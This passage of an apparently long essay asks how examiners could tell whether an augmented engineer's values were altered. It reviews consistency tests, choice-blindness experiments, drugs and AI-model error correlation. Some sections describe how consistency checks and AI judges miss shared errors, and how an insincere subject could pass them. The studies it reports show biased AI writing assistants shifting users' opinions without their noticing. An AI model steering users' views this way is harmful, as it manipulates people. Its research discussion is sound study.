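These experiments make it likely that an augmentation shared by ten people would make their errors overlap, but they don't show by how much. Three minutes with a chatbot is a weak influence that people can argue with or ignore, whereas an implant might act all day without its user noticing. *Technohybridism* points out that most experiments on AI assistance cover single sessions or limited samples, so they don't show what years of use would do. But ten people with the same implant would have lived different lives, which should make some of their errors differ. AI models trained on the same text lack that source of difference.

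There is no answer key for values, so the engineer's project would have to guess how strongly people's errors correlate. Ten people would count as about 5.3 independent ones if the guess were 0.1, but only about 1.2 if it were 0.8.

The correlation between people's mistakes on factual questions may not be the same for questions about values. Kohli's results offer some encouragement for assuming it is, since the average correlation stayed between 0.33 and 0.46 across four tasks and several ways of asking. But each task involved choosing between two or three answers about a piece of text. An implant that dulled people's discomfort at overruling others wouldn't affect their arithmetic. Their mistakes in sums could be independent while their mistakes about the city's vote were almost identical, and a project that applied the correlation from sums to the vote would treat their agreement as much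 stronger evidence than it was.

Questions closer to values would be a better source. The project could ask each colleague to recall the answers she sealed before her operation, or to predict how the residents of a town will vote on a health plan. If all ten colleagues overestimated support for the plan by a similar amount, the project would have measured a shared error on a related subject. But that error would be about other people, so it would not show that the colleagues were also wrong about themselves.

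Even with a good answer key, researchers can't always test whether errors are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't show that separately written programs fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. They also think the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Researchers who have no right answers to check against have even less reason to assume independence among ten people with the same implant.

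### Whether mixing methods would help

Switching to a model from another company probably wouldn't help much. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. Taking only the best judge from each of the seven companies gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that earlier research found people's writing converges even when they use models from different companies.

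Changing what the tool does may help more. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, some people had only ChatGPT and others had only Claude, and the group's ideas still became more alike. Another group kept its variety. Each person in it had both assistants, which played different roles, for example one raising counterarguments and the other checking the logic. Kumar and colleagues changed the number of assistants and their roles together, so it isn't clear which mattered. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also found that giving an AI varied personas can reduce the similarity between users' ideas, but it too had limited statistical power.

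Gene editing and brain implants differ much more than two chatbots do, and none of these experiments tested a difference that large. Gene editing has no obvious equivalent of an electrode that affects the wrong circuit. The benefit might still be modest. Halving the correlation in Kohli's panel of nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would increase the number of effective votes from 2.2 to only 3.5.

Mixing methods can also make results worse, because the second method may be worse than the first. On Kohli's second set of sentence pairs, the best judge alone beat the whole panel by 6.5 percentage points. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, employers found the best applicants when each used one of the companies' latest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. But nobody can know which judge or model is best without an answer key. If the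 people running a project can't tell which augmentation leaves people's values most intact, they have a good reason to include a second method, even one that raises ability less.

The most useful result of mixing methods might be a disagreement between the groups. Suppose five people with implants and five with edited brain cells held similar views before their procedures. If the implant group then moved 20 points towards welfare and the other group didn't move, the researchers would know, even without an answer key, that the two methods had affected people's answers differently. They would still have to find out whether the implants changed what people value or just made them better at following the argument.

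## Consistency tests

An examiner can also run a consistency test, which compares the engineer's answers with one another. If she says on Monday that a city may reject a health plan and on Friday that it may not, either at least one answer is wrong or she has changed her mind. The examiner can notice the conflict without knowing which answer is right or involving other people, which makes the test attractive when there is no ground truth.

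### Asking again after a delay

The simplest consistency test is to ask the same questions twice, some weeks apart, and allow for noise in the answers. If each answer on the hundred-point scale is typically off by 10 points, two answers from someone who hasn't changed will typically differ by about 14 (10 × √2), and about one pair in six will differ by 20 or more. Averaging the changes over 50 questions with unrelated noise reduces the typical error to 2 points, so a general move of 5 or 6 points towards welfare would stand out.

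The delay gives her time to forget her first answers, which matters because people like to stand by what they have said and sometimes defend choices they never made. But an answer can persist for weeks even if it was never her own. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) had 150 students draw a random number and say whether they would buy each of six items, such as a keyboard or a dinner, for that many dollars. The students then stated the most they would pay. Each extra dollar in the random number raised the stated amounts by about 24 cents at first, and still raised them by about 14 cents among students who came back eight weeks later. Most of the students had forgotten the number by the final session.

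In a follow-up with 362 people, Yoon and Fong compared valuations a week apart. People who had seen a low or middling random number, which partly shaped their valuations, changed those valuations less than people who had seen no number.

If both of the engineer's interviews take place after her operation, comparing them can reveal only what changed between them. An implant that moved her 20 points in its first week and then had no further effect would leave her later answers stable. The test could still detect an implant whose effect was growing, or a device that garbled her message differently from one day to the next.

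### Asking linked questions

An examiner who doesn't want to wait can ask questions whose answers constrain each other. If the engineer would let a city reject a plan that saves 100 lives, she should also let it reject an otherwise identical plan that saves 50. If she prefers plan A to plan B and plan B to plan C, she should prefer A to C. The examiner can also present a claim and its opposite at different points in a long interview and see whether she accepts both.

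Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, built a consistency check into an experiment. They played an unpleasant noise to 132 people at MIT, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. After each answer, the computer asked whether they would accept 5 cents less, and whether they would accept 5 cents more. If their replies contradicted the price they had named, it pointed this out and asked them to reconsider.

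This gave people every chance to make their answers consistent, but the first question still influenced them. People who had started with 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and people who had started with 10 cents asked for about 40. Ariely and colleagues think that a first valuation is often partly arbitrary and that people then keep later ones in line with it. They point out that someone who remembered all her past choices, and accepted that preferences should be transitive (as with plans A, B and C), would never break that rule. Her choices would seem to come from settled preferences even if she had none at the start.

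Arbitrary numbers probably influence people's valuations less than these early results suggest. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, reports a meta-analysis of 53 studies that found a moderate effect, smaller than in the first experiments. But even a small shift caused by an arbitrary number shows that a person can pass the test with a valuation she didn't hold beforehand.

### Checking choices against one another

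Economists apply the same idea to people's choices, so they don't have to rely on what people say. Suppose a woman buys fruit on two days when the prices are different.

| Prices | Cost of 2 apples and 4 oranges | Cost of 4 apples and 2 oranges | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, oranges $2 | $10 | $8 | 2 apples and 4 oranges |
| Apples $2, oranges $1 | $8 | $10 | 4 apples and 2 oranges |

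On the first day she pays $10 for the orange-heavy basket when the apple-heavy one costs $8, so she apparently prefers oranges. On the second day she pays $10 for the apple-heavy basket when the orange-heavy one costs $8. If she prefers more fruit to less, no fixed ranking of baskets could explain both purchases, because each time she could have had the other basket and $2 worth of extra fruit.

Her purchases break the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, if a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she likes one basket at least as much as another, she must never buy the second when the first would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices obey the rule if and only if someone with a single stable ranking, in which more is always better, could have made them all.

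Most people break the rule occasionally, so researchers need to measure how badly. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) describes the critical cost-efficiency index as arguably the most common measure. To calculate it, researchers pretend that the woman had only a fraction of the money she spent each time, and ignore any alternative that this smaller sum wouldn't have covered. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. With 90% of her $10, she could still have bought the other basket and had a dollar left over, so the contradiction remains. With 80%, she could only just have afforded it, so her choice is compatible with liking the two baskets equally. Her index is therefore 0.8, and she wasted at most 20% of her money.

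The woman's tastes might also have changed overnight. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) argues for describing violations as waste, because an observer can calculate waste from prices and purchases but can't observe a change in preferences. That is sensible in economics, but it leaves open whether preferences changed, which is what an examiner of the engineer wants to know.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave the test to more than a thousand Dutch adults. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between two accounts, with a different exchange rate each time. The average score was 0.881, and 45% scored above 0.95. People with more education scored higher. People who scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, 15–19% more household wealth, even compared with people of similar income and education.

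Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, ran a similar experiment with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and also analysed two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shops. Simulated customers who chose at random scored above 0.9 only 1.5% of the time in the experiment and 6.2% in the shops, so most customers' choices were far more consistent than chance would produce. But customers' scores in the experiment were uncorrelated with their scores in the shops. An examiner therefore can't test the engineer with money and assume that the result applies to her values. It would be better to have her divide a city's budget between residents' health and their say in decisions, at many rates of exchange.

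### Why an implanted value would pass

All of these tests check whether a person's answers could have come from one stable set of values, whatever those values are. Choi and colleagues write, "Any consistent preference ordering is admissible." If an implant made welfare the engineer's only concern, she would put the whole city budget into health at every rate of exchange and score a perfect 1. Someone who cared only about control would also score 1.

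A creature can pass a consistency test without being able to reflect on its values. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worms choose as if they were maximising utility.

People can also stay consistent when their preferences differ from their usual ones. Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar*, found that drinkers well above the legal limit for driving obeyed the rule about as often as sober people did. Women with more alcohol in their blood were more willing to take risks, though men were not. The drinkers chose how much to drink, so alcohol may not explain the whole difference. Still, consistency alone would have given an examiner no reason to trust a sober woman's stated attitude to risk over a drunk woman's.

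An experiment with brain stimulation comes closer to the engineer's case. In *Focal stimulation of the temporoparietal junction improves rationality in prosocial decision-making*, Li, Ball and colleagues (2020) passed a weak current through people's scalps while they made 50 decisions about dividing money between themselves and a charity. The group that received one form of stimulation had an average consistency index of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for a sham group. The stimulated group also gave away more (39% against 33%), although that difference could be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.054). Li and colleagues suggest that the current helped the brain to calculate values more precisely. If so, the extra generosity might be what these people wanted all along, but it might equally be a new preference that the current produced. The higher consistency index fits both explanations, so an examiner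 who relied on it would have trusted the stimulated group's preferences more without knowing whether the current had changed them.

### Shared contradictions

Consistency tests can also reveal some of the errors a group shares. Gorbett and colleagues worked out how to do this without an answer key and tried it on 15 AI models from five families, the largest more than 200 times the size of the smallest. Each model judged pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", one claim at a time. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they have made the same mistake, whichever claim is false. The proportion of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on the models' shared error. Unlike methods that estimate error rates from agreement, this one doesn't assume that the models make their mistakes independently.

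Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of these, both also accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and a consistency test can't distinguish them from correct ones.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can use the answers alone to establish more than those 6 errors. The corresponding upper bound is the number of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful. If that number were 90, the examiner would know only that there were between 6 and 90 shared errors. In the researchers' own data, on three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was typically false, while the lower bound could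 establish only 2% to 11%. (These figures correct for some models' habit of saying yes to almost everything.)

The proportion of errors that stay hidden depends on how consistent the judge is. The researchers asked the models directly and also used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. They trained some probes on only one claim from each pair and others on both. Training on both pushes a probe towards giving opposite verdicts on opposite claims. The table shows what happened to the shared errors on a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Each row omits the cases where one judge contradicted itself and the other was consistently wrong.

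| Source of the verdicts | Shared errors visible as contradictions | Shared errors where both judges were consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own answers | 74% | 5% |
| Models' own answers, corrected for saying yes too often | 33% | 29% |
| Probes trained on one claim from each pair | 20% | 50% |
| Probes trained on both claims | 5% | 73% |

A second type of probe showed the same pattern, with 62% of shared errors visible after training on one claim and 37% after training on both. Gorbett and colleagues observe that a judge trained to answer opposite claims consistently will make almost no visible errors, however many it makes in total.

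Pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but pairs from different families still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With the other type, pairs from different families did slightly worse (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

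Some arithmetic shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Keeping the higher correlation but cutting each model's error rate to 15% would lower it to 6.8%. So a project might gain more from one augmentation that seldom disturbs people's values than from combining two that often do, if it could tell which augmentations seldom do.

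Finding the hidden errors is harder than establishing that some exist. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on examples of shared errors. On familiar kinds of material, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On datasets it hadn't seen, this fell to about 65%. Nobody has a collection of known errors about augmented people's values to train such a detector on.

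An examiner could still use the paired claims with the engineer and her nine colleagues. One pair might be "A town's vote against a health plan should always stand" and "Officials should sometimes override a town's vote against a health plan." If all ten people accept both, the examiner learns, without an answer key, that they are all confused about the same thing. Good pairs are harder to write about values than about numbers, because the method requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true. Someone might accept both "People's welfare comes first" and "People's own choices come first" because she is thinking of an epidemic for the first and of choosing dinner for the second.

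### The better she reasons, the less a pass is worth

Augmentation should make people better at noticing when their answers conflict. Evidence from ordinary people suggests this. Choi and colleagues found higher consistency scores among the better educated, and Chen and colleagues found that cognitive ability affected consistency in their experiment. An implant that improved memory would also help, because the engineer could check each answer against what she had said before.

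This makes a perfect score much less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before augmentation, people with intact values contradict themselves on 5% of linked pairs, and people whose values someone has recently altered do so on 10%, because a new value clashes with old habits. Someone with intact values would then get through 50 pairs without a contradiction about 7.7% of the time, and someone with altered values about 0.5% of the time, so a perfect score would multiply the examiner's odds that the values are intact by about 15.

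If augmentation lets both kinds of people catch and repair nine out of ten of their contradictions, the rates drop to 0.5% and 1%. People with intact values then get a perfect score 78% of the time and people with altered values 61% of the time, so a perfect score multiplies the odds that someone's values are intact by only 1.3. If the engineer repaired every contradiction, the examiner would learn nothing from a pass.

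The examiner could disguise the links between questions, or spread the questions over several years, which might work for a modest augmentation. But the engineer is likely to be better at spotting the links than the examiner is at hiding them. If she is insincere, the same skill will help her keep her answers consistent.

### What a failure can still show

Augmentation reduces the evidential value of a pass more than that of a failure. In the example above, a contradiction is twice as likely to come from someone with altered values as from someone without them, both before and after augmentation. But contradictions become rarer. The examiner would expect about five in 50 pairs from an unaugmented person with altered values, and one in 100 pairs from an augmented one.

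When a person who rarely contradicts herself does so repeatedly, the device is worth inspecting. Software that turns brain signals into text might garble her message at random, which would produce the kind of inconsistency these tests detect. The tests would miss a device that always made the same substitution, because its errors would be consistent.

Testing old choices together with new ones may produce the most useful failures. Suppose the woman in the fruit example had an operation between the two days and made many other choices before and after it. If each set of choices is consistent but the two sets contradict each other, something changed in between. A project could collect the earlier choices by having the engineer divide the imaginary city's budget before her operation. The method would miss some changes, because different preferences don't always lead to contradictory choices.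 It also couldn't distinguish better reasoning from damage, since she might have learned something about cities in the meantime.

### Whether an authentic person should be consistent

Using a consistency score to judge someone's values assumes that consistent values are healthier than inconsistent ones. Ordinary people's values aren't perfectly consistent. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. An operation that removed his desire to abstain would make him more consistent, but nobody would think it made him more himself. If the engineer scored 0.88 before her operation and 1 afterwards, she may have learned to think more clearly or lost a value she used to weigh.

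A person who cares about conflicting things can still give consistent answers, though. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* applied the revealed-preference rule to moral dilemmas. A person could break the rule up to 152 times across 21 scenarios, but the study concluded that people can balance conflicting moral values and still make coherent judgments. Likewise, the engineer could care about both control and welfare, trade one for the other at a steady rate, and pass the test.

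She would fail a consistency test if she wavered, perhaps favouring control after reading about a bullying official and welfare after visiting a hospital. Some wavering is only carelessness, and correcting it would do her no harm. But if she hasn't made up her mind, two conflicting answers may be the most accurate report she can give. Pressing her to reconcile them, as the computer did in the noise experiment, could create a preference she didn't have.

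So an examiner should know which questions she was inconsistent about before the operation. The repeated questioning used beforehand to identify her settled views would also show this. If she later becomes more decided about everything, from city votes to how she spends her weekends, her reasoning has plausibly improved in general. If she still wavers about her weekends but no longer hesitates when control and welfare conflict, the implant may have weakened her concern for one of the two.

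## Experiments in which the original preference was known

With ordinary volunteers, researchers can record what someone prefers, alter either the preference or the record of it, and see whether the person objects.

### Defending a choice you didn't make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected picture instead. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps straight away, and at most 26% when suspicions mentioned afterwards are included. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. The researchers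 named the effect choice blindness.

Independent raters judged people's reasons for "choosing" the wrong face to be as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair after they had picked a blonde. A few described the face they had really chosen, for example by praising a smile when the wrong face looked solemn. The engineer would also sound confident and detailed when explaining her new view about welfare, but those qualities didn't distinguish real reasons from invented ones in this experiment.

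Shoppers are only slightly better at noticing when the jam or tea they chose has been swapped for another. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, they noticed a third of the swaps in one supermarket experiment, and only half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether moral opinions could be swapped. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of some statements next to the original ratings. One of these statements weighed citizens' welfare against their personal integrity, which is close to the engineer's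 question.

People corrected 47% of the reversals, but 69% of people missed at least one, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just given. They were more likely to correct a reversal when their original rating was extreme, though they still missed 31% of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

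Perhaps these people had no settled opinion before the experiment. Hall and colleagues resist that conclusion because it would mean that half of Sweden has no real view on the most prominent current moral issues. It may still be true of some participants on some statements.

### Opinions that stayed changed

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether a false record of a person's opinion can change that opinion. In their first experiment, 140 people used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political proposals. The software then moved two of each person's marks to the other side of the scale. Participants went over these and two unaltered answers with the experimenter, and could press a button to change any that looked wrong. They corrected 48% of the altered answers. They rated the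 same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again after a week.

Of the false answers people had accepted, 73% were still on the wrong side of the midline a few minutes later and 41% after a week. In a second experiment with 232 people, the figures were 67% and 47%. Only 11–17% of unaltered answers crossed the midline.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to accept a false answer if they hadn't been confident of the original, and unconfident people might have changed their minds anyway. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, whether or not the person corrected it, since the software chose at random which ones to alter. On a hundred-point scale, altered answers moved about 13 points further than unaltered ones within minutes, and about 5 points further after a week. In the second experiment the differences were 12 and 7 points. The average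 lasting effect was modest, but it came from a single conversation in which nobody tried to persuade anyone.

Participants did persuade themselves. Half of them only read their answers aloud, and the other half also explained them. Across both experiments, accepting a false answer moved people's later ratings towards it by about 17 points if they had only read it aloud, and by about 10 points more if they had also explained it. In the second experiment, even people who corrected a false answer moved slightly towards it, and they moved further the longer they had spent on it.

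The effect doesn't always last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that swapping faces changed people's preferences at first but not a week later, according to Strandberg and colleagues. The effect is still a reason to question the engineer carefully, because colleagues who keep asking her to justify her new view may strengthen it. An examiner should collect her answers before asking for her reasons.

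### Failing to notice, or failing to say so

The main reply to choice blindness is that people know more about their choices than they report when simply asked "why did you choose this?" Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces but questioned people differently after one of the three swaps. They gave the picture back face down, and a trained interviewer helped the participant relive the moment of choosing by asking what they had seen, heard and felt. When participants drifted into justifications or general remarks, the interviewer brought them back to that moment. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after this interview, compared with 33% without it.

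Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can access how they decide if someone guides them. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that people remember what they chose much better if they go over the choice before seeing a false answer. The engineer has already lived with her new view for a year. An interviewer could still ask her to relive a specific occasion before the operation when someone overruled a colleague, but those memories are older and she would be recalling them with an altered brain.

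More recent work suggests that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with 64 people and eight swaps each. Participants mentioned a little over half of the swaps at the time. The researchers then told them about the trick, showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped. Participants picked out 65.5% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned (83% for colour photographs and 29% for faces). Their pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they said anything. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway.

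These results are convincing for the photographs, where 90% of people's picks were right, but less so for the faces, where more than a third were wrong. People might also have worked out afterwards which pictures had been swapped, without noticing at the time. The result of the political experiments is hard to explain by saying that people noticed the false mark and kept quiet. Anyone who did that could have given their real opinion on the paper questionnaire, yet many people's opinions had moved. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people in such experiments change their minds, and that their memory of the original answer fades. That may be what happened, but a false mark on a tablet is a poor reason to change a political opinion.

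People are more willing to report a swap when they have a reason to blame someone else for it. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted the task with a fake computer error, which an actor then fixed while seeming either competent or incompetent. On the next swap, 44% of participants who had met the incompetent actor reported that the face was wrong, compared with 11% who had met the competent one and 13% who had seen no error. By the final swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The engineer's examiners would presumably seem highly competent, so she might hesitate to tell them that their record of her was wrong.

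Telling people directly that mistakes may happen has helped less. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, researchers altered eyewitnesses' identifications, and warnings helped the eyewitnesses notice the changes sooner but not more often.

| What the researchers swapped | Reported at the time | Reported by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, by card trick (Johansson and colleagues) | 13% | 26% at most |
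| Eyewitness identifications | 19% | 61% |
| Moral opinions on paper (Hall and colleagues) | 41% | 47% |
| Colour photographs on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 56% | 92% |
| Faces on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 60% | 72% |

The rates vary too much with the material and the questioning for any single figure to apply to the engineer. But the left-hand column is more relevant, because the right-hand column includes people who spoke up only after someone asked about odd events or explained the trick, and nobody can explain a trick to the engineer without knowing whether there was one.

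People also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people who reached an outcome they had wanted by making the wrong movement rejected it with very high confidence. So the engineer could also be wrong if she says that an old answer was never hers.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

Unlike swapping someone's answers, giving her a drug affects her brain and can act on the preference itself, which is closer to what an implant might do. Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2010 that citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, made healthy volunteers more likely to judge it wrong to harm one person to save several, at least when the harm was emotionally vivid.

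In a later experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Crockett's team had volunteers choose between amounts of money and numbers of painful electric shocks, which either they or a stranger would receive. Most people want more money to hurt a stranger than to be hurt themselves. Citalopram made volunteers less willing to accept shocks for either person. Levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that the body turns into dopamine, reduced their extra concern for the stranger. Neither drug changed how painful the shocks felt.

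An examiner who met only the volunteers on levodopa would have had no reason to suspect that the drug had changed their preferences. Their choices made sense, and many unmedicated people also care no more about a stranger's pain than about their own.

It is harder to say whether the volunteers could tell that their preferences had changed. Researchers in a blinded trial can ask people to guess whether they took the drug or the placebo, but someone may guess correctly because she feels sick, without noticing any change in how much she cares about strangers. In the experiment with shocks, different people took the drug and the placebo, so no volunteer had her own undrugged choices to compare with. The researchers knew how the group would have chosen on average, but not how any one person would have. The same is true of Li and colleagues' experiment on brain stimulation and giving to charity.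 A better test of self-knowledge would have each person choose once on the drug and once on the placebo, then show her both sets of choices and ask which was more like her.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, who asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that finished their sentences and favoured one side. They were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

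*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended this to 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments (the researchers had published their plans in advance). The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and whether felons should vote. Again, people's stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The researchers tried warning people about the bias beforehand and telling them about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, although both methods can protect people from ordinary misinformation.

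A warning might fail because the writer learns that the assistant is biased, but not which of her thoughts she would have had without it. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*) that few people realise a chatbot is pushing them towards a view. They might well object if they did. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports how 1,501 writers felt about the ways AI could distort their writing. Of the distortions the study had observed, they were most tolerant of seeming clearer and more relevant, and least tolerant of seeming politically more extreme or less open to changing their views.

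Some researchers have also measured each person before and after contact with an AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, first alone and then with a biased AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time, and working with it made their own judgements more biased. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with descriptions from an AI. Their stereotyping grew stronger or reversed, depending on which way the researchers had slanted the descriptions.

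These influences were brief and people could have ignored them, as with the three-minute chatbot conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The shifts may also have faded afterwards.

### Whether a more able person would notice

In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, participants also answered three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and participants had to work out the price of the ball (5 cents). People who solved more of the puzzles corrected more of the false answers. In the researchers' statistical model, an otherwise average participant would correct about 38% of the false answers if they solved none of the puzzles and about 68% if they solved all three.

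Participants with higher puzzle scores were more likely to catch a false answer, but there was no sign that they were better protected once they had missed one. Their scores had no significant effect on how far their opinions moved afterwards. Arguing for a false answer also strengthened its effect, so a very able person who missed a change might argue herself into it more thoroughly than most. This is a guess, and participants who spoke for longer in defence of a false answer didn't shift significantly further. The results also come from only three puzzles given to young Swedes, which is weak evidence about people far cleverer than von Neumann.

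Better memory may not help the engineer much either. In the swapping experiments, the researchers falsified the record of a person's preference but, at least at first, left the preference alone, so participants who clearly remembered their first answers could spot the change. The engineer's preference may have changed even though her record of what she used to think is accurate. She can remember every word she said about the city's right to vote down a health plan, agree that she meant it, and believe she has since learned better.

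### Planting changes to calibrate a check

These experiments suggest a way to find out how well a check works. Researchers would change some volunteers' preferences on purpose, leave others' unchanged, and have examiners apply the check to everyone without knowing whose preferences had been changed.

Suppose each group has 100 volunteers, and the check flags 80 of those with a planted change and 10 of those without one. A flag then makes the examiner's odds that a volunteer has a planted change 8 times as high (0.80 / 0.10). A pass multiplies those odds by about 0.22 (0.20 / 0.90), so an examiner who started at 50% would end at about 18%. The unchanged group is as important as the changed one, because a check that flagged everybody would also catch every planted change.

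Researchers could also plant changes of different sizes to find the smallest one the check can detect. They could vary the method, using a false record for some people, a slanted assistant for others and a drug for the rest, because a check that detects only false records may just be testing memory. Spreading a 20-point change over several months would show how much worse the check does when no single step is large.

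An examiner could run a more limited test with the engineer herself. The project would mix altered copies of some of her sealed answers from before the operation with accurate copies of others, and ask her to pick out the false ones. If she rejected the false ones and accepted the true ones, the examiner would know that she still remembered well what she used to say. If she couldn't tell them apart, the examiner should give little weight to her statements about how her values had developed. The examiner would need to tell her the truth and correct the record soon afterwards, because she is about to advise on AI and some of Strandberg and colleagues' false answers still affected people a week later.

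Results for planted changes may not hold for unplanned ones. Suppose a check catches 80% of planted changes but only 30% of those an implant causes. If the examiner is initially 50% confident that the engineer has changed, a pass should lower her confidence to about 44%, but she will lower it to 18% if she relies on the rate for planted changes. Testing more volunteers wouldn't correct this error. Even a check that catches 30 planted changes out of 30 could, by the usual 95% standard, still be missing almost one in ten changes of the same kind, and the result isn't evidence about other kinds.

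The check may well do worse on the changes an implant causes. Researchers can plant only changes they have thought of, and they will tend to choose ones they can produce quickly, measure easily and undo. Volunteers also keep most of what people use to notice a change, including their old emotional reactions and usual way of reasoning, whereas an implant could alter these along with the value. Of the methods tried so far, drugs come closest to doing this, because they can change how someone weighs harm in many decisions at once. If a check did well with false records and slanted assistants but badly with drugs, it would probably do badly with implants too.

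## Truth-telling incentives and brain measurements

The volunteers in those experiments had little reason to lie about a face or a jar of jam, but the engineer may have a strong one because her advice could affect the goals of powerful machines. If she is insincere, she can prepare for an interview or a consistency test. An examiner could respond by paying her so that she earns the most by answering honestly, or by taking brain measurements.

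### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum, which involves no drug. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as:

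score = log (actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than the group predicted and below zero if it is less common. In the full version, people also earn points for accurate predictions.

The method works only if people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose an examiner asks a group whether a city may reject a health plan that would save lives. People who privately think yes expect 50% of the group to say yes, people who privately think no expect 30%, and everybody knows that opinions differ in this way. Someone who thinks yes will believe that the others are underestimating how common yes is, so she expects it to beat the average prediction. Someone who thinks no expects the same of no. If each person treats her own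 estimate as exact, these are the scores she expects (using natural logarithms):

| Her real opinion | Share she expects to say yes | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | +0.26 | −0.17 |
| No | 30% | −0.15 | +0.10 |

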